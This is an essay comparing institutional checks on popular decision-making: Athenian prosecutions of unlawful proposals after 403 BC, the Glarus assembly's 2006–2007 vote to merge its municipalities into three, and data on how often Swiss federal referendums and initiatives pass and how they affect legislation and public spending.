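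Hansen and Canevaro disagree about much of this, mainly over a document inserted in Demosthenes' speech *Against Timocrates* that describes an annual general review of the laws. According to Hansen (2019), most scholars at the beginning of this century thought the document was authentic, until Canevaro rejected it in 2013 as a late forgery. Hansen (2016) defended its authenticity at length. Canevaro (2018) replied in *The Authenticity of the Document at Demosth. or. 24.20–3* that the procedure described in the speech itself was for enacting new laws and could start at any time of year.

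In Hansen's view, the Athenians decided every year whether to keep their laws, while in Canevaro's, an old law stood until someone proposed a better one, which would have made the laws somewhat more stable. Canevaro's case looks stronger on this point, because a later editor could more easily have misunderstood the procedure than a speaker could have misdescribed it to a jury that knew it.

Historians also disagree about who the lawmakers were. Many describe them as separate boards of citizens. Harris (2022), in *Law and Economic Growth in Ancient Athens*, considers the question settled and says they were the Assembly itself, meeting in a special session. On Harris's view, the citizens who passed decrees also passed the laws, and their restraint was a slower procedure they had imposed on themselves.

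### Two ways to prosecute a proposal

Athens enforced these rules by prosecution. Before or after the Assembly voted on a decree, a citizen who thought it unlawful could swear to indict its proposer, which suspended the decree until a court had heard the case. The indictment could delay a decision the people had already made, though Madison complained that nothing in Athens could.

The indictment for an unlawful proposal (*graphe paranomon*) was older than the reforms. The earliest securely dated case comes from 415, and in 406 the crowd's threats forced Euryptolemus to withdraw such an indictment. After 403, however, a prosecutor had a definite body of law to appeal to. He had to name the laws that the decree contradicted and attach their texts to the charge. In Demosthenes' *Against Aristocrates* (on Perseids), the prosecutor does this clause by clause. The decree allowed the immediate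 seizure of anyone who killed a mercenary commander. He objects that it does not require the killing to be wrongful and that it ignores a law on hostages.

A second indictment, created at the end of the fifth century, was for proposing a law that was not *epitedeion*, often translated as "expedient". Canevaro argues that the word means "fitting". Herodotus uses it when he describes Marathon as the part of Attica most suitable for cavalry. On this reading, a new law had to fit in with the laws Athens already had. Demosthenes compares a bad law to a counterfeit coin, which damages trust in all the others.

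The man who proposed a decree or a law could not be punished for it after a year. Historians have usually held that a court could still annul the decree itself at any later date, but Carawan finds little evidence for this. Laws, however, could still be challenged after a year. *The Procedure of Demosthenes' Against Leptines* concerns one such trial, in which only Leptines' law was at stake.

An ordinary jury heard both kinds of case. *Making direct democracy work* (Lyttkens, Tridimas and Lindgren, 2018) describes how Athens chose the jurors. Each year the city drew 6,000 men by lot from volunteers aged thirty or over, and those chosen took an oath. On each court day, a second lottery selected jurors from those who turned up and a third assigned them to courts, which made bribery difficult. An indictment for an unlawful proposal needed at least 501 jurors. They spent up to a whole day on the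 case, while the Assembly might deal with several questions in a morning.

The jurors also voted in secret. Aristotle says each had two bronze tokens, one with a hollow axle and one with a solid axle, and covered the ends with his fingers so that nobody could see which one he dropped in the urn. This protected jurors from the pressure that had kept opponents of the Sicilian expedition from raising their hands.

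A convicted proposer usually paid a fine, which could be ruinous, and after three convictions he lost the right to make proposals. A prosecutor who won less than a fifth of the votes, which meant fewer than 101 out of 501, owed 1,000 drachmas. This was at least 400 days' pay at the wages Lyttkens and colleagues give for the later fourth century. Harris, in *The Crown Trial and Athenian Legal Procedure in Public Cases* (2019), adds that such a prosecutor lost the right to bring any public case.

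Despite the rule, a determined man could use an indictment simply to obstruct. Early in 336 the Council approved a gold crown for Demosthenes, and his rival Aeschines blocked it by indicting the proposer, Ctesiphon. The case did not come to trial until 330 (Carawan, 2019, *How the "Crown Case" Came to Trial and Why*). Aeschines then failed to win a fifth of the votes, according to the *Lives of the Ten Orators* (translated in 1936), a collection traditionally, but probably wrongly, credited to Plutarch.

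Lyttkens and colleagues, who rely largely on Hansen's research, give 35 known indictments for unlawful proposals between 403 and 322 BC. That is about one every two years, though the Assembly met about forty times a year. The true number must have been far higher. The politician Aristophon was reputed to have been acquitted of this charge seventy-five times. Kucharski (2021), in *Hyperides and Aristophon*, treats the figure as an anecdote, but it would have been a pointless boast if such trials were rare.

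Many of the known cases concerned honours such as Demosthenes' crown. Athenians may have indicted decrees about wars and treaties less often, or fewer records of those indictments may have survived. Either way, the surviving evidence does not show that the courts regularly stopped disastrous policies.

### Hyperides after Chaeronea

In 338 Philip of Macedon defeated Athens and Thebes at Chaeronea, and the Athenians expected him to march on the city. The politician Hyperides proposed to free the slaves, grant citizenship to resident foreigners, and move the women, children and sacred objects to Piraeus. According to a speech against Aristogeiton, he also wanted to restore the rights of citizens who had lost them, so that all classes would fight together.

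The Assembly passed Hyperides' decree, and Aristogeiton indicted it. He had a good legal case, because the law allowed citizenship grants to only one man at a time and Hyperides wanted to admit thousands of foreigners at once.

According to the *Lives*, when people accused Hyperides of ignoring the laws, he hardly denied it. He answered that the Macedonians' shields had cast a shadow over his eyes, and said, "It was not I, but the Battle of Chaeroneia, that proposed the decree." The jury acquitted him.

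By then the danger had passed, because Philip had offered mild terms, and Athens seems never to have freed the slaves. The jurors could be generous to a patriot whose plan no longer required anything of them. *Precautionary Constitutionalism in Ancient Athens* interprets the city's main institutions as protection against the worst political outcomes that also somewhat limited what the city could achieve. But if Philip had marched on Athens in 338, Aristogeiton's indictment could have made the worst outcome more likely by delaying the city's defence until a trial was held.

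The acquittal also bears on an old dispute about how juries decided these cases. Harris holds that they judged whether a proposal broke the law and left policy to the Council and the Assembly. He cites a passage in which Demosthenes calls it shameless to defend an unlawful decree on grounds of policy. Hansen thinks the trials were mainly political. Demosthenes wrote the passage for a prosecutor to deliver, and he probably included it because he expected the defence to argue policy. The story about Hyperides suggests that such a defence could succeed, but it comes from a late collection of anecdotes, and the jurors left no record of their reasons.

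### Why review by ordinary citizens might steady policy

Athens had several hundred ordinary citizens check legislation, a job modern states usually give to expert judges. These citizens might have been just as changeable as the Assembly. In *Judicial Review by the People Themselves*, Carugati, Calvert and Weingast (2023) identify two dangers in this arrangement, unpredictable verdicts and partisan ones. They use a formal model and historical evidence to argue that Athens avoided both because its institutions gave politicians the right incentives and its citizens broadly agreed on the value of constitutional democracy. They consider both conditions necessary.

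A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the incentives could work. Policies lie on a line from 0 to 10. The existing policy is at 3, and a speaker wants to move it as high as he can. If a rival indicts his decree, each juror supports either the decree or the existing policy, whichever is closer to his own view. The speaker thinks the middle juror's view is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 6. A decree at *x* survives if the middle juror's view is above (*x* + 3) ÷ 2, the halfway point between the existing policy and the decree.

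| Decree at | Chance that the court upholds it | Speaker's average gain | Average gain if conviction costs him 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 per cent | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 75 per cent | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 7 | 50 per cent | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 25 per cent | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| 9 | 0 per cent | 0.00 | −2.00 |

The speaker does best to gamble on 6 if there is no penalty, but the risk of one leads him to propose 5, which the jury is certain to uphold. His rival knows this and does not prosecute, because he would lose and might have to pay 1,000 drachmas. The court has therefore moderated the decree without hearing a case. If Athens worked this way, counting the trials would understate the effect of the indictment.

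The example assumes that politicians can guess roughly what jurors want, that those wants change little from year to year, and that jurors vote on policy. Harris objects strongly to the last assumption. Reviewing an earlier book by Carugati, he complains that she applied Calvert's method for elections to an imaginary trial that could never have taken place in Athens, and ignored the jurors' oath to follow the laws. His objection to the imaginary trial is fair. But the incentives would work similarly if the jurors differed about how strictly to read the laws, as long as a speaker could guess how strict most of them were.

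The assumption that speakers could predict a jury's verdict is more doubtful on close questions. If 52 per cent of the 6,000 men on the panel favour a decree and a random 501 of them hear the case, the majority side will lose about 17 per cent of the time. With the same split among the citizens, the majority side would lose in an Assembly of 6,000 only about once in three thousand meetings. At 55 per cent, the risk with a jury falls to about 1 per cent. Juries could therefore steady policy when opinion was clearly on one side, but they made it depend more on chance when the city was nearly evenly divided.

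An Athenian court was more than a second sitting of the Assembly, even if the same men often sat in both. Jurors were older, swore an oath and voted in secret, and a third of adult citizens were too young to serve. Treating the jury as simply another sample of the people would make an indictment much like the second vote on Mytilene. Hansen rejects that comparison in *Demos, Ekklesia, and Dikasterion*, partly because the Athenians used the word *demos*, "the people", for the Assembly and not for the courts.

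Lyttkens and colleagues have another explanation for the stability of Athenian politics. Athens had no parties, and its leading speakers seldom stood for election, so politicians had few ways to measure their support. A trial over a crown gave them one, because the jury's ballots were counted one by one. Once a politician knew that his rival could reliably win a majority, he had less reason to keep fighting. This would explain why Athenians spent so much effort prosecuting one another over honours, though the explanation is hard to test with 35 cases.

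### Eighty-one years without a coup

No Athenian faction overthrew the democracy between 403 and 322, when Macedon ended it after defeating a Greek revolt that Athens had led. The victorious general Antipater demanded the leading anti-Macedonian speakers, and the Assembly voted to hand them over. Demosthenes took poison, and Antipater had Hyperides killed.

The reforms did not make the Athenians gentle or particularly successful. A jury condemned Socrates to death in 399. In 356 the generals Timotheus and Iphicrates refused to fight a sea battle in a storm, and a colleague accused them of treason. A court later fined Timotheus a hundred talents. Athens also executed Lysicles, one of the generals defeated at Chaeronea. The Assembly had given up the last of its political trials to the courts in about 355, but commanders still had reason to fear going home after a defeat. When the general Chares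 captured Sestos in 353, he killed the men and enslaved everyone else, as Athens had done at Melos. Diodorus reports this without mentioning a vote.

Athens also lost most of its remaining allies in a war from 357 to 355. Demosthenes persuaded the Assembly to send Olynthus help against Philip, but Philip still destroyed the city in 348.

The reforms may not fully explain the eighty-one years of internal peace. Carugati and Ober's *Democratic Collapse and Recovery in Ancient Athens* dates the democracy from 508, so it had already lasted ninety-seven years without any of these reforms before the coup of 411. Harris argues that the rule of law was well established in the fifth century, with accountable officials and equality before the law, and that the trial of the generals was an exception. If so, the reformers improved a system that already worked fairly well.

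Many Athenians in 403 had lost relatives to the Thirty, and for decades anyone who proposed an oligarchy would have had to explain why it would be different this time. That consensus against oligarchy might have been enough to protect the democracy. Carugati and colleagues consider this kind of consensus necessary, so they do not attribute the democracy's survival to the courts alone. The indictment had already existed in 411, but it could not protect the democracy once a frightened Assembly had voted to suspend it.

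Athens lost its democracy in 411, 404 and 322, each time within about two years of a military catastrophe. It suffered no defeat on that scale between 403 and 338, so the reforms faced no comparable test for most of the period. The democracy survived such a defeat at Chaeronea in 338, but Philip chose not to occupy the city or change its government, whereas in 404 the Spartans had left a garrison to help the Thirty.

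## Glarus, 2006–2007: a Swiss open-air assembly reconsiders

After 403 BC the Athenians kept their Assembly but changed the rules around it, presumably because they blamed the old rules for much of what had gone wrong. Glarus, a mountain canton of about 38,000 people in eastern Switzerland, is a good place to test that view because its citizens still meet outdoors and vote by raising their hands. In May 2006, after more than an hour of debate, they voted to merge their 25 municipalities into three, which neither the government nor parliament had recommended. Eighteen months later they met again to decide whether to reverse the merger.

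### How the Landsgemeinde works

The assembly, or *Landsgemeinde*, normally meets once a year, in May, and decides on the canton's laws and constitution. Beforehand, the canton sends voters a printed booklet called the memorial, which explains each proposal and gives the cantonal parliament's recommendation. The main sources for the merger are one of these booklets, Kanton Glarus' *Memorial für die ausserordentliche Landsgemeinde des Kantons Glarus 2007* (2007), and the official minutes, Kanton Glarus' *Protokoll der ausserordentlichen Landsgemeinde vom 25. November 2007* (2007). The authorities wrote the booklet to defend the merger, but it also prints the opponents' case at length.

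Any voter who attends can speak, and can move to amend a proposal, reject it, postpone it or send it back for more work. An amendment must relate to the subject of the proposal. The Landammann, who heads the government, chairs the meeting and judges by eye which side has raised more hands. The assembly votes on amendments first and on outright rejection last.

Voters at the Glarus assembly can help write the text they vote on, as Athenians could, while Swiss voters with a postal ballot can only choose among the texts printed on it. The canton regards this as the great advantage of an assembly over a ballot, but it also means that the assembly can adopt something nobody has prepared for.

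### From ten municipalities to three

Before the reform, Glarus had about 70 local bodies, because schools, poor relief and the old citizens' corporations were often run separately from the village councils. Many of the smaller municipalities depended on subsidies. Between 1975 and 2006, municipalities in the Sernftal, a side valley, received 8,635 francs per resident from the equalisation funds, while those around the town of Glarus received 95 francs.

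A project team of some fifty people held eleven workshops and recommended nine municipalities in 2005. The government preferred ten, and parliament agreed after a public consultation. Parliament also considered a plan for three and commissioned an extra report on it, but clearly rejected it because too many details were unsettled. The memorial for the 2006 assembly mentioned this briefly, so careful readers knew of the plan, its possible savings of about 6 million francs a year, and parliament's objection.

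Fourteen people spoke on 7 May 2006. The first wanted no mergers, and four others supported him. The fourth speaker moved the plan for three municipalities. He argued that if every municipality had to merge, none would feel singled out, and that three would match the canton's existing planning regions. He also said that three municipalities would save 2 million francs a year more than ten would. In 2007 officials estimated the difference at about 1.5 million francs a year, or some 40 francs per resident. Another speaker wanted seven municipalities. Two more asked the assembly to send the bill back so that the authorities could work out a plan for three properly.

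The assembly clearly refused to send the bill back. It then voted against merging Näfels with Mollis but in favour of merging the municipalities around the town of Glarus, which changed the official plan from ten municipalities to eight. Next it chose three municipalities over this amended plan, and in the final vote it chose three over no merger.

This looks rash. The voters turned down the option of ordering a proper plan for three municipalities and deciding on it later, and adopted the unfinished one. Parliament had to tidy up the constitutional text afterwards, and the sum set aside to even out the municipalities' finances rose from 16 to 20 million francs. But the idea itself was not far-fetched. The reform's own guiding principles had called for at most seven municipalities, and the assembly had defied the authorities before without obvious harm. In 2002 it voted for five government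 departments against their advice, and they had carried out that decision by 2006.

### How the order of voting may have mattered

The authorities later conceded that the result came from a dynamic possible only at a Landsgemeinde. They added that some people who opposed any merger had probably not shown it in every vote. Mathias Vögeli, mayor of the village of Rüti, told the 2007 assembly that those who wanted no change had chosen the wrong tactics. It is unclear from these remarks exactly what these people did, but some may plausibly have voted for three municipalities because they expected such a radical plan to lose in the final vote.

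An invented example shows how this could backfire. Suppose that 1,000 people attend. Of these, 400 want to keep 25 municipalities, with the official plan as their second choice. Another 350 want the official plan; the second choice is three municipalities for 300 of them and 25 for the other 50. The last 250 want three municipalities, with the official plan as their second choice.

| Vote | Everyone votes sincerely | Opponents of merging back three as a tactic |
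|---|---|---|
| Official plan or three? | Official plan, 750 to 250 | Three, 650 to 350 |
| Winner or no merger? | Official plan, 600 to 400 | Three, 550 to 450 |

The tactic gives its users the outcome they like least, even though three-quarters of the people in the ring would have preferred the official plan. Nobody knows whether this happened in 2006, because nobody recorded how many people voted each way.

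Federal voters avoid this trap when they face an initiative and a direct counter-proposal, because they vote on each text separately and also mark which they prefer. In the example, both plans would beat the existing arrangement, and the official plan would win the preference question by 750 to 250. A voter who wanted neither would gain nothing by marking the one he disliked more as his preference. An assembly could vote on the same three questions by show of hands, so if tactical voting did decide the matter in 2006, the problem was the order of voting, which could be changed without abolishing the assembly.

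### The challenge

Opponents took two complaints to the Federal Supreme Court, which dismissed them in November 2006 as far as it considered them. The court held that the number of municipalities had been on the agenda, so an amendment from ten to three was allowed. A more serious objection relied on Article 118 of the cantonal constitution, under which the municipalities concerned must themselves decide any change to their existence or boundaries. If they cannot agree, the Landsgemeinde can decide at the request of parliament or one of those municipalities. The court said the official plan for ten would have had the same alleged defect, so the objectors should have raised it before the meeting. It did not decide whether the merger violated the article.

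The government argued that the assembly had lawfully written a special procedure for this one reform into the constitution. Both chambers of the federal parliament then approved the constitutional change. But an opponent at the 2007 assembly quoted a federal minister as saying that since 1997 such approvals had no longer involved checking how a canton reached its decision. The authorities' claim that the court and the federal parliament had confirmed the whole process was therefore too strong.

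In June 2007 a committee began collecting signatures for an extraordinary Landsgemeinde, which at least 2,000 voters can demand, and by the end of August it had enough. The committee called the decision unprepared and said that many voters had not understood its consequences. It argued that the merger would destroy villages that worked well, cost a great deal and save little. It also complained that the 2006 memorial had never mentioned Article 118. Kanton Glarus replied that the government had explained the matter in its bill to parliament, but this does little to address the complaint, which was about what the voters received.

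The authorities, who had lost the argument in 2006, now defended the result. They said the plan for three municipalities had come from the people, that 25 were too many, and that some 500 people had been working on the merger for over sixteen months. They also asked why the committee had waited so long. A member later explained that it had acted because a year's work had produced so little. Even the names of the new municipalities were still undecided.

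### 25 November 2007

So many people came to the second assembly that the Landammann, Robert Marti, asked those already in the ring to move closer together. He also asked them not to applaud or jeer, and to accept the result. This was the first Landsgemeinde at which sixteen-year-olds could vote.

Eighteen people spoke on the merger, eight of them for repeal. David Reifler said that courage meant questioning oneself rather than holding blindly to a badly prepared decision, and that villages wishing to merge could still use the work already done. Several young speakers disagreed among themselves about which choice would give them a better future. Supporters of the merger used a dialect slogan meaning roughly that one's word is binding. Erich Leuzinger answered that the constitution bound the canton, and he thought the merger violated it. Thomas Hefti, the mayor of Schwanden, had not originally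 favoured three municipalities. He left open whether the first decision had been lawful, but said it now had legal force and the canton should stop going back and forth.

When the crowd grew restless, Marti limited the number of remaining speakers. The last two, speaking for parliament and the government, defended the merger. The assembly then rejected repeal. The minutes from Kanton Glarus give no margin, but a few minutes later the chairman of the parliamentary committee called the decision clear. Although he had supported the winning side, anyone in the ring could have contradicted him. The assembly also rejected a citizen's proposal to turn the whole canton into a single municipality.

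The second vote is better evidence of what people wanted than the first, because it offered only two choices and nobody could gain by voting against their own preference. It shows that most of those present preferred three municipalities to 25, though not that they preferred three to ten. The government had told voters they could propose another number, but nobody did. Going back had also become less attractive since 2006, because it would have meant stopping a reform that hundreds of people were already working on.

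Still, a passing mood would probably not have survived eighteen months of organised opposition. Athens reopened its decision on Mytilene after a day, only just in time to stop it from being carried out, whereas the Glarus merger would not take effect until 2011. That gave opponents time to go to court and collect signatures, and if they had won, the merger could have been cancelled before any village lost its separate status.

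### What the merger changed

The three municipalities, Glarus Nord, Glarus and Glarus Süd, began work on 1 January 2011. In an English account written soon afterwards, Kanton Glarus praised the reform for making the canton more competitive and its services more professional. The account's figure of 6 million francs in annual savings was still a target, calculated before the merger, with the largest share, about 1.9 million, coming from administration. The canton also reported that the project had cost clearly less than the 20 million francs set aside. Most of that money was meant to reduce the debts of poorer municipalities, so the lower cost does not show that the new administrations were cheaper to run.

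The effect on participation is just as hard to judge from the official case. The authorities argued that the merger would give voters more power, because villages too small to run schools or other services alone had handed them to joint bodies that citizens could not control directly. This is a fair point, but each citizen's vote now counted for less, because the average municipality grew from about 1,500 residents to nearly 12,700 on the 2006 figures. Some villagers also had a long journey to the municipal assembly, so the planners suggested providing transport and holding preliminary meetings in the villages.

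### Objections to the form

Neighbours and employers in the ring can see how a person votes. Eight people were willing to oppose the government in front of thousands in 2007, but people who make speeches are the least likely to be intimidated, so their example is weak evidence about the rest. It is also unclear which way the pressure ran. A man standing among friends from a small village may have found it awkward to vote to abolish it, while elsewhere in the ring it may have been harder to vote against a reform that young people called their future. A secret ballot would have removed this doubt and produced a count.

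Attendance is a more serious problem. The minutes record only that "a very large number" of voters came. As in Athens, the people who attend are not a random sample. People who are ill, at work or looking after someone cannot vote by post, and better speeches or a longer memorial would not help them.

Some people in Glarus wanted to settle the merger by ballot. The authorities ruled this out because it would first require a constitutional change, which only the Landsgemeinde can make. The people who can attend therefore decide whether those who cannot will get a vote. Similarly, the men of Appenzell Innerrhoden, the other canton with a Landsgemeinde, long used theirs to keep women out.

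## Swiss federal votes since 1848: what passes and how long it takes

Officials count the ballots in federal votes, unlike the raised hands in Glarus, so we can work out how often the Swiss accept a proposal.

### Who gets a yes

By March 2024 the Swiss had voted on 666 federal proposals, according to the Federal Statistical Office's summary sheet *Politics* (2024). Half of those votes were in the previous 39 years. From June 2024 to 29 November 2026 they voted on 27 more and accepted eight, which leaves the overall rates unchanged to the nearest per cent. The last column gives separate rates for 1970 to 2024, calculated by Ezzaini, Wüthrich and colleagues in *The World of Referendums* (2024).

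| Route to the vote | Proposals, 1848 to November 2026 | Accepted | Accepted, 1970 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory referendum | 228 | 75 per cent | 78.1 per cent |
| Optional referendum | 219 | 58 per cent | 70.1 per cent |
| Popular initiative | 246 | 11 per cent | 10.4 per cent |

The FSO's *Votations populaires* (2025) counts an initiative and its counter-proposal as one vote. Ezzaini and colleagues list counter-proposals separately, and 58.6 per cent of those since 1970 passed.

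Swiss voters reject most popular initiatives but accept about three-quarters of parliament's amendments, although both change the constitution and need the double majority. The difference probably has more to do with how the proposals are drafted than with a dislike of change. Parliament can rewrite an amendment until it satisfies the parties that might defeat it. An initiative committee has to fix its text before it collects the first signature, and parliament cannot change the text afterwards.

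In the first decades after 1848, according to Swissinfo, male voters used the mandatory referendum to express their discontent and rejected most of what the authorities proposed.

The averages also obscure days such as 29 November 2026, when voters went against the government twice. Le News' *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise and back easing of arms export rules* (2026) reports that 59.8 per cent of voters and every canton backed an initiative against noisy fireworks despite the government's opposition, and 55.2 per cent of voters rejected the government's own increase in value-added tax. The fireworks initiative was the twenty-seventh to pass since 1891 and the fifteenth this century.

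### From the first signature to the vote

The law sets a time limit for each stage of an initiative. The limits below come from *Faktenblatt Volksinitiative* (2025), a fact sheet by the Parlamentsdienste, parliament's staff.

| Stage | Usual limit | Longest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Committee collects 100,000 signatures | 18 months | 18 months |
| Government reports to parliament | 12 months after submission | 18 months, if it drafts a counter-proposal |
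| Parliament decides on its advice | 30 months after submission | 42 months, if one chamber backs a counter-proposal |
| Voters decide | 10 months after parliament | 16 months, around a federal election |
| Whole process | 4 years 10 months | 6 years 4 months |

The fireworks initiative took about four and a half years. Private citizens began collecting signatures in May 2022 and submitted them eighteen months later. According to taz's *Referendum in der Schweiz*, 137,193 were valid. Parliament drafted a milder ban as an indirect counter-proposal, but the lower chamber rejected it in the final vote in June 2026 because the Greens thought it too weak and the right-wing Swiss People's Party thought it too strong. Parliament now has two years to write the law that the initiative requires, according to cash's *Klare Mehrheit will Knallerei am 1. August einschränken*. The new rules may therefore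 not apply to the 1 August national holiday until 2029, about seven years after the first signatures.

The process can go faster. In April 1934 a movement that included the fascist National Front began collecting signatures for a complete rewrite of the constitution. The Swiss voted on it in September 1935, less than seventeen months later, when Germany and Italy were both dictatorships. A yes would have forced new elections to both chambers of parliament. Even without a long delay, more than 70 per cent voted no.

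Most initiatives either never reach a vote or are voted down. By September 2018 committees had launched about 460 since 1891, according to Limmattaler Zeitung's *Neun von zehn Initiativen zum Scheitern verurteilt*. Of these, 332 had gathered enough signatures, 213 had come to a vote and 22 had passed, or fewer than one in twenty of those launched. Some of the 119 that had enough signatures but had not come to a vote were still waiting for one, so not all had been withdrawn. In 2013, Année Politique Suisse records, ten initiatives failed for lack of signatures and committees withdrew four others.

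A committee usually withdraws an initiative because parliament has offered it something. Between 2007 and 2023, parliament dealt with 98 initiatives that proposed a finished text. It advised voters to reject 90 of them and gave no advice on the other eight. Adding up the figures of the Parlamentsdienste shows what became of the 90:

| Parliament's answer | Initiatives | Withdrawn | Rejected by voters | Accepted by voters |
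|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counter-proposal | 56 | 5 | 48 | 3 |
| Indirect counter-proposal (usually a law) | 26 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Direct counter-proposal (an amendment) | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

Committees withdrew 19 of the 34 initiatives that parliament answered with a counter-proposal, but only 5 of the 56 others. When they withdrew in favour of a direct counter-proposal, voters accepted parliament's version six times out of seven. The 11 per cent acceptance rate therefore understates how much influence initiatives have.

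Voters accepted six of the 15 initiatives that stayed on the ballot despite a counter-proposal, and three of the 51 that reached it without one. Parliament probably makes counter-proposals mostly when it fears losing, so the higher acceptance rate does not show that they help initiatives pass.

### Laws that opponents could have challenged

The optional referendum also has much of its effect without a vote. According to the Parlamentsdienste's *Faktenblatt Referendum* (2024), parliament passed 936 acts from 2007 to 2023 that opponents could challenge by referendum. Only 52 came to a vote. Voters rejected 18, which is 2 per cent of all the acts and 35 per cent of those put to a vote.

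If its opponents can collect the signatures, a parliamentary majority therefore has about a one in three chance of losing the whole law. A concession that would persuade them to give up is worth making if it reduces the law's value to the majority by less than about a third. The real odds differ from one law to another, but this calculation explains how a procedure that so rarely overturns laws could influence many of them.

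The political scientist Leonhard Neidhart argued in 1970 that the referendum had turned Swiss lawmaking into a system of negotiation, because the authorities learned that before sending a bill to parliament they should consult any organisation that could force a vote on it. The political history fits his argument. After 1874 the Catholic Conservatives repeatedly used the new referendum to defeat the governing Radicals' laws, and in 1891 the Radicals gave them a seat in the government.

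It is hard to tell how many laws the threat of a referendum changes today. A law may go unchallenged because its drafters struck a good bargain, or because nobody outside the ministry cares about it. The bargaining also favours groups with enough members and money to gather the signatures in time. A compromise between business associations and trade unions may be stable even if most voters would have chosen something else.

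Voters are also deciding on more challenged acts of Parliament, either because Parliament has become worse at avoiding challenges or because opponents have become better at making them. There were seven such votes between 2007 and 2011 and 21 between 2019 and 2023. Voters rejected eight of the 21 acts.

### How support falls during a campaign

On 27 September 2026 Swiss voters rejected an initiative to raise the share of food that Switzerland produces for itself to 70 per cent, promote plant-based food and protect drinking water. Only 27.48 per cent voted for it, according to Anews. It had looked capable of winning in August, when the first poll for the Swiss Broadcasting Corporation, reported in Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today*, found 47 per cent for it and 49 per cent against.

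Undecided people cannot account for the fall from 47 per cent support in the poll to 27.5 per cent in the vote, because only about four in every hundred people polled were undecided. It is also hardly believable that supporters simply stayed at home. Even if all 53 opponents and undecided people in every hundred had voted no, about 27 of the 47 supporters would have had to abstain to produce that result. Unless the poll was badly wrong, many people changed their minds in a few weeks.

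The information available to voters changed along with their opinions, though critics of popular rule could call the shift fickle, as they did the Athenians' reversal over Mytilene. Opponents argued that reaching the target would require the state to intervene heavily in what farmers grew and people ate, and warned of higher food prices. Several environmental groups that had backed the initiative withdrew their support.

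An initiative often begins with an aim most people like, and the campaign then draws attention to its drawbacks. In June 2026, for instance, voters rejected an initiative to cap the population at ten million, and gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse Juni 2026* (2026) found that doubts about the remedy contributed more to the defeat than disagreement about the problem. A voter who likes the aim but distrusts the text can sensibly vote no, because the constitution then stays as it is and somebody can propose a better text later.

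Support for an initiative does not always collapse before the vote. The last poll before the fireworks vote put the yes side at 63 per cent, according to Blick's *26 Initiativen erfolgreich*, and the initiative passed with nearly 60. The pollster Lukas Golder, quoted in cash's *Feuerwerksinitiative gemäss Hochrechnung mit 61 Prozent angenommen*, thought that people had liked the idea from the start and that voters tend to stay sympathetic when opponents do not work hard to explain a proposal's weaknesses. If he is right, voters are not inherently resistant to initiatives, and much depends on whether anyone argues against them.

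Voters can also decide by following the recommendations of parties and the government. Ezzaini and colleagues found that, in all but three of the four-year parliamentary terms since 1979, more than three-quarters of federal votes went the way the government recommended. This is weaker evidence that voters follow the government's advice than it seems, because the government usually recommends rejecting initiatives, most of which would fail anyway, and it can drop or soften a bill it expects to lose. Voters follow its advice much less often on counter-proposals.

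Party loyalty has limits too. In November 2025 only 21.7 per cent of voters supported an inheritance tax proposed by the youth wing of the Social Democrats. *VOX-Analyse November 2025* (gfs.bern, 2026), based on a survey of 3,349 people entitled to vote, found that voters thought the proposal too extreme and that only a bare majority of the party's own sympathisers supported it.

Money is the hardest influence to measure. The political scientist Hanspeter Kriesi, who used newspaper advertising to estimate campaign spending, concluded in 2009 that spending mattered mainly in close votes. But both sides spend more when they expect a close vote, which makes it hard to separate the effect of spending from how contested the question already was. Campaigns did not have to disclose their finances until March 2024. Those that spend more than 50,000 francs on a federal vote must now do so and name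 their large donors, which should eventually allow better estimates.

Some of the fiercest campaigns have ended in lopsided results. In 1922 the Social Democrats proposed a one-time levy of 8 to 60 per cent on fortunes above 80,000 francs. The campaign reached church pulpits and sports grounds, according to Blick's *Das sind die grössten Abstimmungs-Flops*. Turnout exceeded 86 per cent, but only 12.96 per cent voted yes. Critics since Plato have expected a poor majority to accept this sort of promise to take money from a small rich minority.

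### What voters know

Kriesi also wrote the most thorough study of whether Swiss voters understand what they decide, *Direct Democratic Choice* (2005). He used surveys conducted after federal votes between 1981 and 1999. Respondents said how they had voted and whether they agreed with the main arguments for and against each proposal.

Kriesi distinguished between voters who relied on the arguments and those who took a shortcut, such as following a party or trusting the government. Most voters' opinions on the arguments fitted their vote, and arguments mattered even to many of the less attentive. People who knew little about a proposal were less likely to vote. He attributed much of this pattern to the political elite, whose divisions determine which arguments the public hears.

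This is encouraging but not conclusive. A man who voted no because his party told him to may later agree with the party's arguments for the same reason, and it is hard to tell from a survey after the vote whether the arguments persuaded him. Voters' reasons can also be false. An Athenian who voted for the Sicilian expedition because he believed Egesta would pay for it would have passed this test, but Egesta had much less money than it claimed.

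Uninformed people tend to abstain, which raises the average competence of those who vote. But average turnout in the five years to 2024 was 49.7 per cent, so any decision may reflect only the wishes of the better informed half of the electorate.

### Public spending where citizens vote on it

Critics also fear that people will vote themselves benefits and leave others to pay. The best evidence comes from the cantons, many of which require a popular vote on large new spending items, a procedure that does not exist at federal level. The thresholds vary widely. According to Ezzaini and colleagues, Uri requires a vote on new spending from 500,000 francs, while Lucerne requires one on single projects above 25 million.

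In *Budget Referendums and Government Spending* (2003), Lars Feld and John Matsusaka compared the cantons' budgets between 1980 and 1998. After allowing for differences in income, population and other influences on spending, they estimated that a mandatory budget referendum reduced spending by 19 per cent in the median canton. This is a very large effect for a single rule, and it suggests that citizens are thriftier than their representatives when asked to approve a particular expense.

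Thrifty voters might have adopted the referendum because they were thrifty, and their cantons would then have spent less even without it. Patricia Funk and Christina Gathmann tried to account for this in *Does Direct Democracy Reduce the Size of Government?* (2011). They collected data on all the cantons from 1890 to 2000, which let them compare each canton with itself before and after it changed its rules. They also used instrumental variables, a statistical method that tries to isolate rule changes that did not result from changes in what voters wanted. With that method, they estimated that a mandatory budget referendum cut cantonal spending by 13 to 19 per cent.

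Estimates differ partly because researchers use different methods. Comparing cantons with each other mixes the effect of the rule with lasting differences between, for example, a rural Protestant canton and a large city. Comparing a canton with itself over time removes those differences but relies on cantons that changed their rules, which may have been unusual. Instrumental variables require assumptions that nobody can fully test. In a later paper (2013), Funk and Gathmann used cantons' results in federal votes to measure how conservative their citizens were, and found that ignoring voters' conservatism exaggerates how much direct democracy restrains spending.

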